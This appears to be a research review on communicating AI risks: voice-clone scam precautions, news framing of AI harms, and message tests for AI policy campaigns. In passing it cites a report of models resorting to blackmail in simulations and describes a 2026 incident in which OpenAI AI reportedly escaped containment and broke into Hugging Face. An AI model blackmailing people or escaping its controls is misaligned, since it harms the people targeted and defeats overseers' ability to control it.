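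In one study, people who faced the fraudster or helped the victim became better at identifying signs of fraud than those who only read the material. The helpers also did better than those who watched, perhaps because giving advice made them work out why the offer was suspicious. These differences had disappeared by the follow-up, but with about 36 people per group, assuming the groups were equal in size, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. It also tested only whether people recognized signs of fraud, not what they do when someone demands money.

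A family could easily combine these ideas by having a son ring his mother, pretend to be in trouble and ask for money, so that she practises hanging up and ringing back. They could repeat the call three months later. No trial seems to have tested this with cloned voices.

### Does the recommended precaution work?

Clear instructions help only if the precaution works. The advice to listen for oddities in a caller's voice is explicit, but people can't follow it reliably. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service and tested the clones on 604 listeners.

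In one test, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time for a real voice and its clone, but typically only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices, so the clones had reproduced something particular to each speaker. In the other test, listeners knew that some voices were AI-generated and heard examples first. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

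Suppose that 100 parents receive a distressed call, and that 10 of the calls use a clone while 90 are real. At those rates, the parents would be suspicious of 6 clones and 29 real children:

0.608 × 10 ≈ 6

(1 − 0.674) × 90 ≈ 29

Only 6 of the 35 suspicious-sounding calls would be clones, and 4 other clones would go undetected. The proportion of clones is invented, but any parent who relied on sound alone would make both kinds of mistake.

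These listeners heard strangers, so parents might do better with their own children's voices. But the listeners had the advantage of being calm and expecting fakes. They were also slightly more accurate with longer clips, and a scammer can keep the clip short by cutting the voice off, as Del Mastro's caller did.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 participants clips of realistic scam scripts, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and many were fairly confident when they were wrong. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The experiment is small and used generic AI voices instead of clones of particular people, but it helps to explain the failure, because the signs that people associate with a human speaker no longer distinguish a human from an AI.

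A call-back avoids this problem, and it works even if the scammer makes a relative's name appear on the screen. Faking the number on an incoming call does not change where an outgoing call goes, so a parent who hangs up and dials the daughter's saved number will reach the daughter's phone.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) replicated a scam call with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from what appeared to be that person's number. Together, the cloned voice and familiar number were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Afterwards, both the recipients and the people whose voices had been cloned saw code words as the only immediate defence.

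That was the opinion of 14 people, and the study did not test whether a code word would have stopped the scam. They also seem to have overlooked the call-back. The two precautions complement each other, because a code word still works if the daughter is asleep or in a lecture and misses her mother's call. But the mother has to remember to ask for it, and the Japanese experiment suggests that this is the difficult part. If she can do only one thing under pressure, hanging up is the better choice, because it also ends the caller's instructions.

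### How often do news reports include precautions?

In Sweden, newspaper articles with more instructions had larger effects on how people behaved during the pandemic. Newspapers don't always include such advice. Ramondt and Ramírez (2020), in *Media Reporting on Air Pollution*, examined 276 newspaper articles on air pollution from 2011 to 2015, comparing two national papers, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with two local papers in California's San Joaquin Valley, one of the most polluted parts of the country.

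| What the article mentioned | All (276) | Local (114) | National (162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to health | 39.9% | 44.7% | 36.4% |
| Any precaution for individuals | 7.6% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Staying indoors | 4.7% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Limiting physical activity | 3.3% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Using an air filter | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

At most 21 (19%) of the 110 articles that mentioned a threat to health also included a precaution. Readers of the other articles learned that the air could harm them but not what to do about it. Witte's model predicts that people in this situation will manage their fear instead of the danger.

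Local papers were not reliably better, even though their readers breathed much worse air. The only significant difference was that local papers more often mentioned limiting physical activity, and that finding is based on seven local articles and two national ones. The study left out weather forecasts, but those typically gave pollution levels without advice.

A newspaper could add a precaution in just two sentences. For example, an article about a fake kidnapping could end by telling readers to hang up and ring the relative's own number. An editor may still see this as a public information notice and cut it to save space, so a charity that supplies a story could make the advice part of the report by putting it in a quotation from the victim or the police.

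### Stories and plain facts

A victim's story might also persuade more people to look at the advice. Aminpour, Helgeson and Ferraro (2022), in *The choice of message and messenger to drive behavior change*, tested this by showing advertisements about wildfire smoke to 1.84 million Facebook users in nine western American states. Half saw an 87-word factual text about the health risks. The other half saw an 89-word story, with closely matching information, about "Alex C.", who had suffered from smoke in the previous fire season.

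The story raised the share of people who clicked on the advertisement by 25.3%, from about 1.26% to 1.57%, or three more clicks for every 1,000 people who saw it. The sample was so large that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. A charity that pays to reach millions of people could gain thousands of extra visitors at no extra cost. A web address ending in .edu instead of .gov, meant to suggest a university instead of the government, made no reliable difference, but many users may not have noticed the address.

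Clicking took people to a page with advice on reducing their exposure to smoke. Aminpour and colleagues could not see whether anyone read it, stayed indoors or bought an air filter. The story may have attracted people who were curious about Alex but did not plan to protect themselves. If so, its advantage in precautions taken would be smaller than 25%.

The story's advantage was larger in areas with fewer recent days of heavy smoke. People who had lived through many such days may have had less need of someone else's experience to make the danger seem real. If the same pattern holds for cloned-voice calls, a story like Colacicco's would increase interest most among people who have never received one. It would also show them the precaution in use, since a call-back saved her from paying.

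## How does the framing of AI risk change what people believe and support?

Journalists have to choose which AI danger a story is about before they can add advice. Reports on cloned voices, lost jobs and human extinction give readers different reasons to worry and suggest different remedies. Researchers have counted which dangers the news covers and run experiments to see how the choice of danger changes readers' opinions.

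### Which dangers the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into a category. The category shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several harms.

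| Category of harm | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images of children, help with building weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
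| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

Only about one article in 14 mentioned an existential danger. That share doesn't measure how prominent those articles were, and in Sweden front-page articles about the pandemic seemed to have more effect than average ones.

The small shares are also the least certain. When the team compared GPT-4o's labels for 1,060 harms with their own, they found that about 15% were plainly wrong. A few hundred mislabeled articles would hardly change the 50.6% share but could substantially change the 1.9% share, which represents only about 300 articles.

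*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, compared news coverage in six countries using different categories, which GPT-4o applied more accurately. The table lists four of these categories and the share of each country's articles on harm from AI that covered each one.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
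|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

South African readers were therefore much more likely than Israeli readers to see AI presented as a threat to jobs or equality. Outlets in both countries wrote most about discrimination and toxic content. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain this, but they did not test it.

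Articles in right-leaning American outlets were more likely than those in left-leaning ones to cover malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination or toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). They were less likely to cover economic, social and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%). The right-leaning figures come from only about 460 articles.

Right- and left-leaning outlets differed more than the categories show. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour. The two groups of readers could agree that AI is biased but want quite different rules. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also gave more attention than left-leaning ones to existential danger (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and less to the environment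 (0.7% against 2.4%).

Both samples leave out most paywalled articles, and both end in October 2024, so coverage may have changed since. They also show only what outlets published, not how it affected readers.

### Articles for and against AI

In May 2024, American researchers ran a survey experiment on about 3,000 people. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read a 405-word article that stressed the dangers of AI in the same areas, such as pupils never learning to write. The control group read only the definition. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

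| Outcome | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have good effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article on risks had the larger effect on every outcome. It also made people slightly more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones, which AI safety campaigners might not want.

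There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The published results give the same pair of figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for AI development and for a separate question about whether its benefits outweigh its risks. That would be a strange coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This left the article groups with a larger share of patient readers, who may have had different opinions from the start.

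The length of a warning may also matter. An earlier American experiment used a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity", and paired some messages with pictures. Of the people who read the warning, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that a longer warning works better.

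Framing may also affect how people weigh risks against benefits. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 1,150 people in Germany a short newspaper article that either praised or criticised robots working alongside factory staff. Among those who read praise, perceived risks and benefits contributed separately to how valuable people thought the robots were. Among those who read criticism, benefits counted for less if people also saw high risks. However, the team fitted a separate model to each group, which is weaker evidence that the groups differed than a direct test would be.

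### Wording and substance

Journalists often write that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that such anthropomorphic language leads people to overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

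Hou and colleagues had 718 of their participants read articles about either the large language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

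To find out whether a single session could change anyone's opinion, the researchers gave the other 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three texts: a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

The packet changed some opinions. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are under one explanation than under another.

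| Opinion | Bayes factor | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 | A change, towards a more negative view |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 37 | A change, towards less confidence |
| Whether AI will replace human work | 7.0 | No change |
| How responsible users are for harm | 4.8 | No change |
| How responsible developers are for harm | 3.3 | No change |

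The Bayes factor of 147,324 makes it very unlikely that readers' opinions about AI stayed the same, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

The result for safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different sets of questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result for the question about society is easier to trust because that question was the same both times.

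The packet discussed at length the danger that humans might lose control of AI, but it had no clear effect on whether people thought this could happen. It also did not lead them to blame developers more. People who are alarmed about AI don't necessarily form a view about who should act, so a campaign for rules on AI companies may need to explain what the companies could do differently.

Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than wording, at least over a single session. They leave open whether years of reading about machines that "think" might have an effect. A charity with limited time should probably focus more on which danger it describes than on removing every verb that makes AI sound human.

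### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe do harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that public attention is limited, and that dramatic stories about extinction take up attention that would otherwise go to biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs, so governments do less about those harms. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would prefer a debate about future machines to one about their current products.

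In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect readers' opinions. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

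Suppose people in the control group rate the impact of biased decisions by AI at 7.0 out of 10. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should give a lower rating, perhaps 6.5. The results would have confirmed the argument only if people had rated present harms as less serious or less likely after reading the catastrophic headlines, and if the drop had appeared again when the experiment was repeated.

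The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed ratings of present harms. "Capability" is how far people think AI could cause the harm, "likelihood" is whether they think it will happen within ten years, and "impact" is how significant they think it would be. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

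| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

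Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction argument predicts. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which was not quite statistically significant after adjustment and did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for June implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so any fall among the June readers was probably small.

The May result may still reflect a real effect. Half of that sample was British, while the June sample was entirely American, and warnings of catastrophe might distract Britons more than Americans. But the June figures should be more reliable, because each person rated several present harms instead of only one. Chance is the simplest explanation for the fall, though another British experiment would be a better test.

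The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a scale from 1 to 5. Headlines that alarm people so little are unlikely to distract them from other worries, so the experiment can't rule out that a much more frightening message would.

In June, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones, which fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) for campaigning on everyday concerns. Yet they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because a threat to humanity is more significant than biased software. Perhaps many respondents did not picture the catastrophe in detail, or the scale left them no room to rate it higher.

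### What happens to attention over months?

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the claim that reading about catastrophe immediately makes people dismiss present harms. But the critics mainly argue that the two compete for attention, and a rating scale doesn't make people choose between them. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses a 9, even though an hour spent reading about one, or £20 donated to it, is no longer available for the other.

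The control group also saw no headlines, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction takes space from another story. If an editor drops a report on a faulty benefits algorithm to make room for the extinction story, readers never learn about the algorithm, but their concern about the harms they already know of could stay the same.

Months of coverage could have effects that five headlines do not. People might gradually come to think of AI as a problem for the distant future, or tire of warnings altogether. Or alarm about catastrophe could make AI a bigger political issue and draw attention to present harms as well. In a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

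Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen people different AI news every week for six months, then asking each to divide a real donation between charities that work on different harms. This experiment would not measure the effect on governments. In 2023 existential risk came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and a minister's time is much scarcer than a survey respondent's. Records of hearings, budgets and new laws would better show whether one set of risks displaced the other in government.

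### From opinions to plans

In all of these experiments, people answered questions in the same session as the reading, and none reports a later follow-up. Participants came mostly from paid online panels and read one side of the argument without the competing stories they would meet in ordinary life. Most of the questions were about their opinions, and hardly any were about things they might do.

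*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closest to measuring behaviour. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a paragraph about how AI could save energy in buildings, a paragraph about how much electricity AI uses, or nothing. In the paragraph on electricity use, which named ChatGPT, participants read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Whether the information was attributed to a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

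The figures below are changes on scales from −100 to +100, compared with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
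| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3* |
| Planned use of chatbots over the next six months | −0.6* | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1* |

Beliefs moved much further than support for regulation. The negative text lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits by 15% of the length of the scale, but raised support for stricter rules by only about 3%. Similarly, the mock news article on AI's risks shifted beliefs about daily life by 13% and support for regulation by between 3% and 4%. One reason may be that people already favoured regulation. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, participants who read nothing averaged +42 on the regulation question, which left less room for an increase.

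Even the small increase is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, just short of significance. An organisation that wants new rules therefore can't assume that a message which makes people gloomier about AI will also make them noticeably more supportive of regulation.

The fall in planned chatbot use is the most interesting result for research on precautions. The text gave people a reason to use chatbots less, although it contained no request to do so, and it named a product that many could easily use less often. The positive text was about buildings, and it increased support for efficient heating and interest in AI thermostats. People seem to have responded to the particular technology they read about, although the positive text also increased interest in chatbot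 subscriptions, which have little to do with buildings.

It is unclear whether anyone actually used chatbots less. After reading about AI's electricity use, some participants may have felt awkward saying they planned to use AI more, and so given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Brodeur and colleagues also asked the more concrete question of whether participants would cancel a paid subscription. They found no clear effect, but only 397 participants had one. They acknowledge that people may not act on such intentions when faced with real costs and household routines. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the change in behaviour was a little over half as large as the change in intention. Participants' chatbot histories six months later would have shown whether there was a similar gap here.

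Across their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed one. Because signing is an action, the signatures could have shown whether warnings of catastrophe lead to a collective precaution. But their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

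## Which messages make people willing to press for action on AI?

No published experiment seems to have counted how many people sign a petition or write to a representative in support of a safety rule after reading different warnings about AI. The closest substitute is a study that asked Americans which messages would move them to act.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* looked for the messages most likely to make people take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen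 messages each time.

This method, called best–worst scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message an 8. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 came up 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

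Suppose people pick a message about jobs as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,300 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.20. A message that people pick equally often as best and as worst scores zero.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across wordings | Women, people aged 65 and over |
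| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Even people without children ranked messages about children second among the themes. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but the youngest adults preferred it to two other themes, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is too strong.

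### What the ranking leaves open

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages balance out at about zero. Some messages would score above zero and others below it whether all of them or none of them would persuade people to write to their representative. The survey had no comparison group that read nothing, which could have shown whether any message made people more willing to act. It also did not record whether anyone signed or wrote anything.

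Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Three different messages about existential risk might likewise have done better or worse.

The preferences of particular groups are less certain than the overall ranking. Each message appeared about 3,540 times overall, so chance could move its score by roughly 0.02 in either direction. In a group of 100 people, each message appears about 333 times, and the margin grows to about 0.08. The true margins are somewhat larger, because one person's answers resemble each other.

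The ranking may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and the cost of living made jobs a more pressing subject in October 2025. Brookings, an American think tank, says public opinion on AI has turned starkly negative over the past year.

The biggest difficulty for a campaign about jobs is that participants in the team's own focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone with that view could pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then enrol on a course instead of writing to a representative.

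A message about jobs therefore has to explain what a government could do. *UK Compass*, a British study, tested five AI policy messages with real-time ratings and found that the strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. Fear alone is no substitute for this information, since the alarming articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment did not make readers blame developers more.

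### Company heads and the Hugging Face break-in

*UK Compass* used a dial test, in which people continuously adjust a rating as they listen to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of such tests with conservative and liberal men and women in the United States, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

The script began with problems that people already knew about, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophic dangers and ended with six proposals:

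- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- they would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

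In August, Engagious told participants about a real incident from July 2026, in which AI from OpenAI escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophic dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

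The incident may well have made the difference, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Effect on people who use AI | It makes them dumber | It dehumanises them |

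The argument about dehumanisation scored much better than the one it replaced, so the August participants may have been more receptive before they heard about Hugging Face. Dropping the three executives could also have helped, if conservatives distrusted them. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of the same script: with the executives, with the incident, with both, or with neither.

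They would also need many more people than a few focus groups include. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. Suppose 3 of 10 conservatives found catastrophe plausible in July and 6 of 10 in August. If both scripts worked equally well, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than one time in three. Focus-group members also influence each other, so ten people in one room provide less evidence than ten people interviewed separately.

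Some other findings may be more useful to campaigners. In July, participants supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that officials would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These are doubts about response efficacy, which a petition could address by explaining who would carry out the tests and what would happen to a company that failed them.

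Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But a better-written case for the industry might have been more convincing.

### Experiments on bias and power

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit, has tested messages on far larger samples. The supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. The results appeared in May 2026, but the experiments ended in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release.

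The messages mostly explained that AI learns from data shaped by an unequal society and can therefore harm disadvantaged groups. The table shows how readers' answers differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What the message explained | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" the biases of society | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
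| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI "amplifies" bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginal |

Readers seem to have learned more from the echo metaphor when the message also mentioned power. However, the FrameWorks Institute tested this only indirectly, by comparing each version with the control group rather than with the other version.

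Chance could also account for some of the results. The three experiments tested 32 messages, and the questionnaire had five sets of questions. Comparing every message with the control group on every set would take 160 comparisons, and about 8 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. The supplement mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

The questionnaires measured support for policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies, and how much a candidate's position on AI mattered to respondents. The published graphs omit these results, which matter more to a campaign, and cover only beliefs about bias and human involvement. Yet FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, claims that talking about power increases support for regulation. In interviews, people who had read about power did suggest tighter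 rules on the industry, but interviews with a few dozen people can't show how much support would rise among the public.

The toolkit also advises campaigners not to lead with the idea that AI is an unstoppable force beyond human control. None of the 32 messages described such a danger, so the experiments could not compare it with bias. The advice rests mainly on about 100 interviews and six focus groups of six people each. Some participants said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness, and began to talk about how people could control it.

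That reassurance may be misplaced, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control. People can worry that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without settling whether the agents were aware of anything. Putting fears of a takeover to rest may help a campaign about biased decisions, but it would undermine a campaign about loss of control.

### Who gives the warning

Engagious' first round suggests that the heads of AI companies make poor messengers for conservatives. Distrust is a plausible reason. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. But the July script never attributed the same warning to anyone else, so conservatives may have rejected the warning itself.

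Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead showed American voters statements by public figures without revealing who had made them. They were working for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against limits on state AI laws.

| Author of the statement | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
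| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | The United States must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's statement is easy to accept because it asks only that developers act morally and proposes no rule. Its lead is therefore weak evidence of which statement would make people press for a rule. The results also can't show how people would respond if the names were restored. Hawley's name might attract Republicans to his statement and put Democrats off it.

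*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that varied the source of a message about AI risk. In April 2026, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about either a visible or an invisible risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated how credible the post was, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science.

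Zhang has published the data and a description of the design, but no results. Each source had about 106 readers, so a comparison between two sources would have a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations. The experiment could detect a large gap in credibility between scientists and AI companies, but might miss a small one. It did not measure willingness to act.

Research on disaster warnings suggests that a message's source can matter. In two online experiments with 599 people in China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that people trusted warnings from the government more than those from an AI. Trust and the intention to take protective action rose further when both gave the same warning. A campaign could apply this by having a union, a church and a group of scientists make the same request, though results about disasters in China may not carry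 over to American politics. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, however, the source made almost no difference.

### The case for leading with everyday harms

The best argument for talking about jobs and children is that people already care about them, so campaigners don't first have to persuade the public that the problem exists. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged in favour of the elite. It found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries.

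Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why existential risk is harder to communicate: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

They also point to Google search interest in "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Searches show curiosity, which may not last, but they are at least a record of what people did.

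Starting with an everyday harm can still produce broad rules. Public anger over such deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors who learn to test chatbots for harm to teenagers could later test them for more dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

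A government could respond to deaths linked to chatbots by setting age limits, which might satisfy most of the public without placing any new rules on the most capable systems. To prevent this, a campaign would have to ask for a rule that also covers those systems from the beginning, while people are still angry.

### The case for stating catastrophic risk plainly

Many people do worry about catastrophe from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself cites polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as the 57% who were concerned about jobs in Seismic's survey. The public may also not have heard the argument that AI poses an existential danger, rather than having heard and rejected it, since few of the articles in Allaham and colleagues' sample mentioned such a danger.

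People also seem to respond when somebody explains the danger at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject, although those who knew more may have started higher.

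In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

Neither result shows what a campaign would achieve among the wider public. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI and had just spent an evening hearing about its dangers. Wilson's readers judged how much their opinions had changed, and some may have exaggerated to please the researcher.

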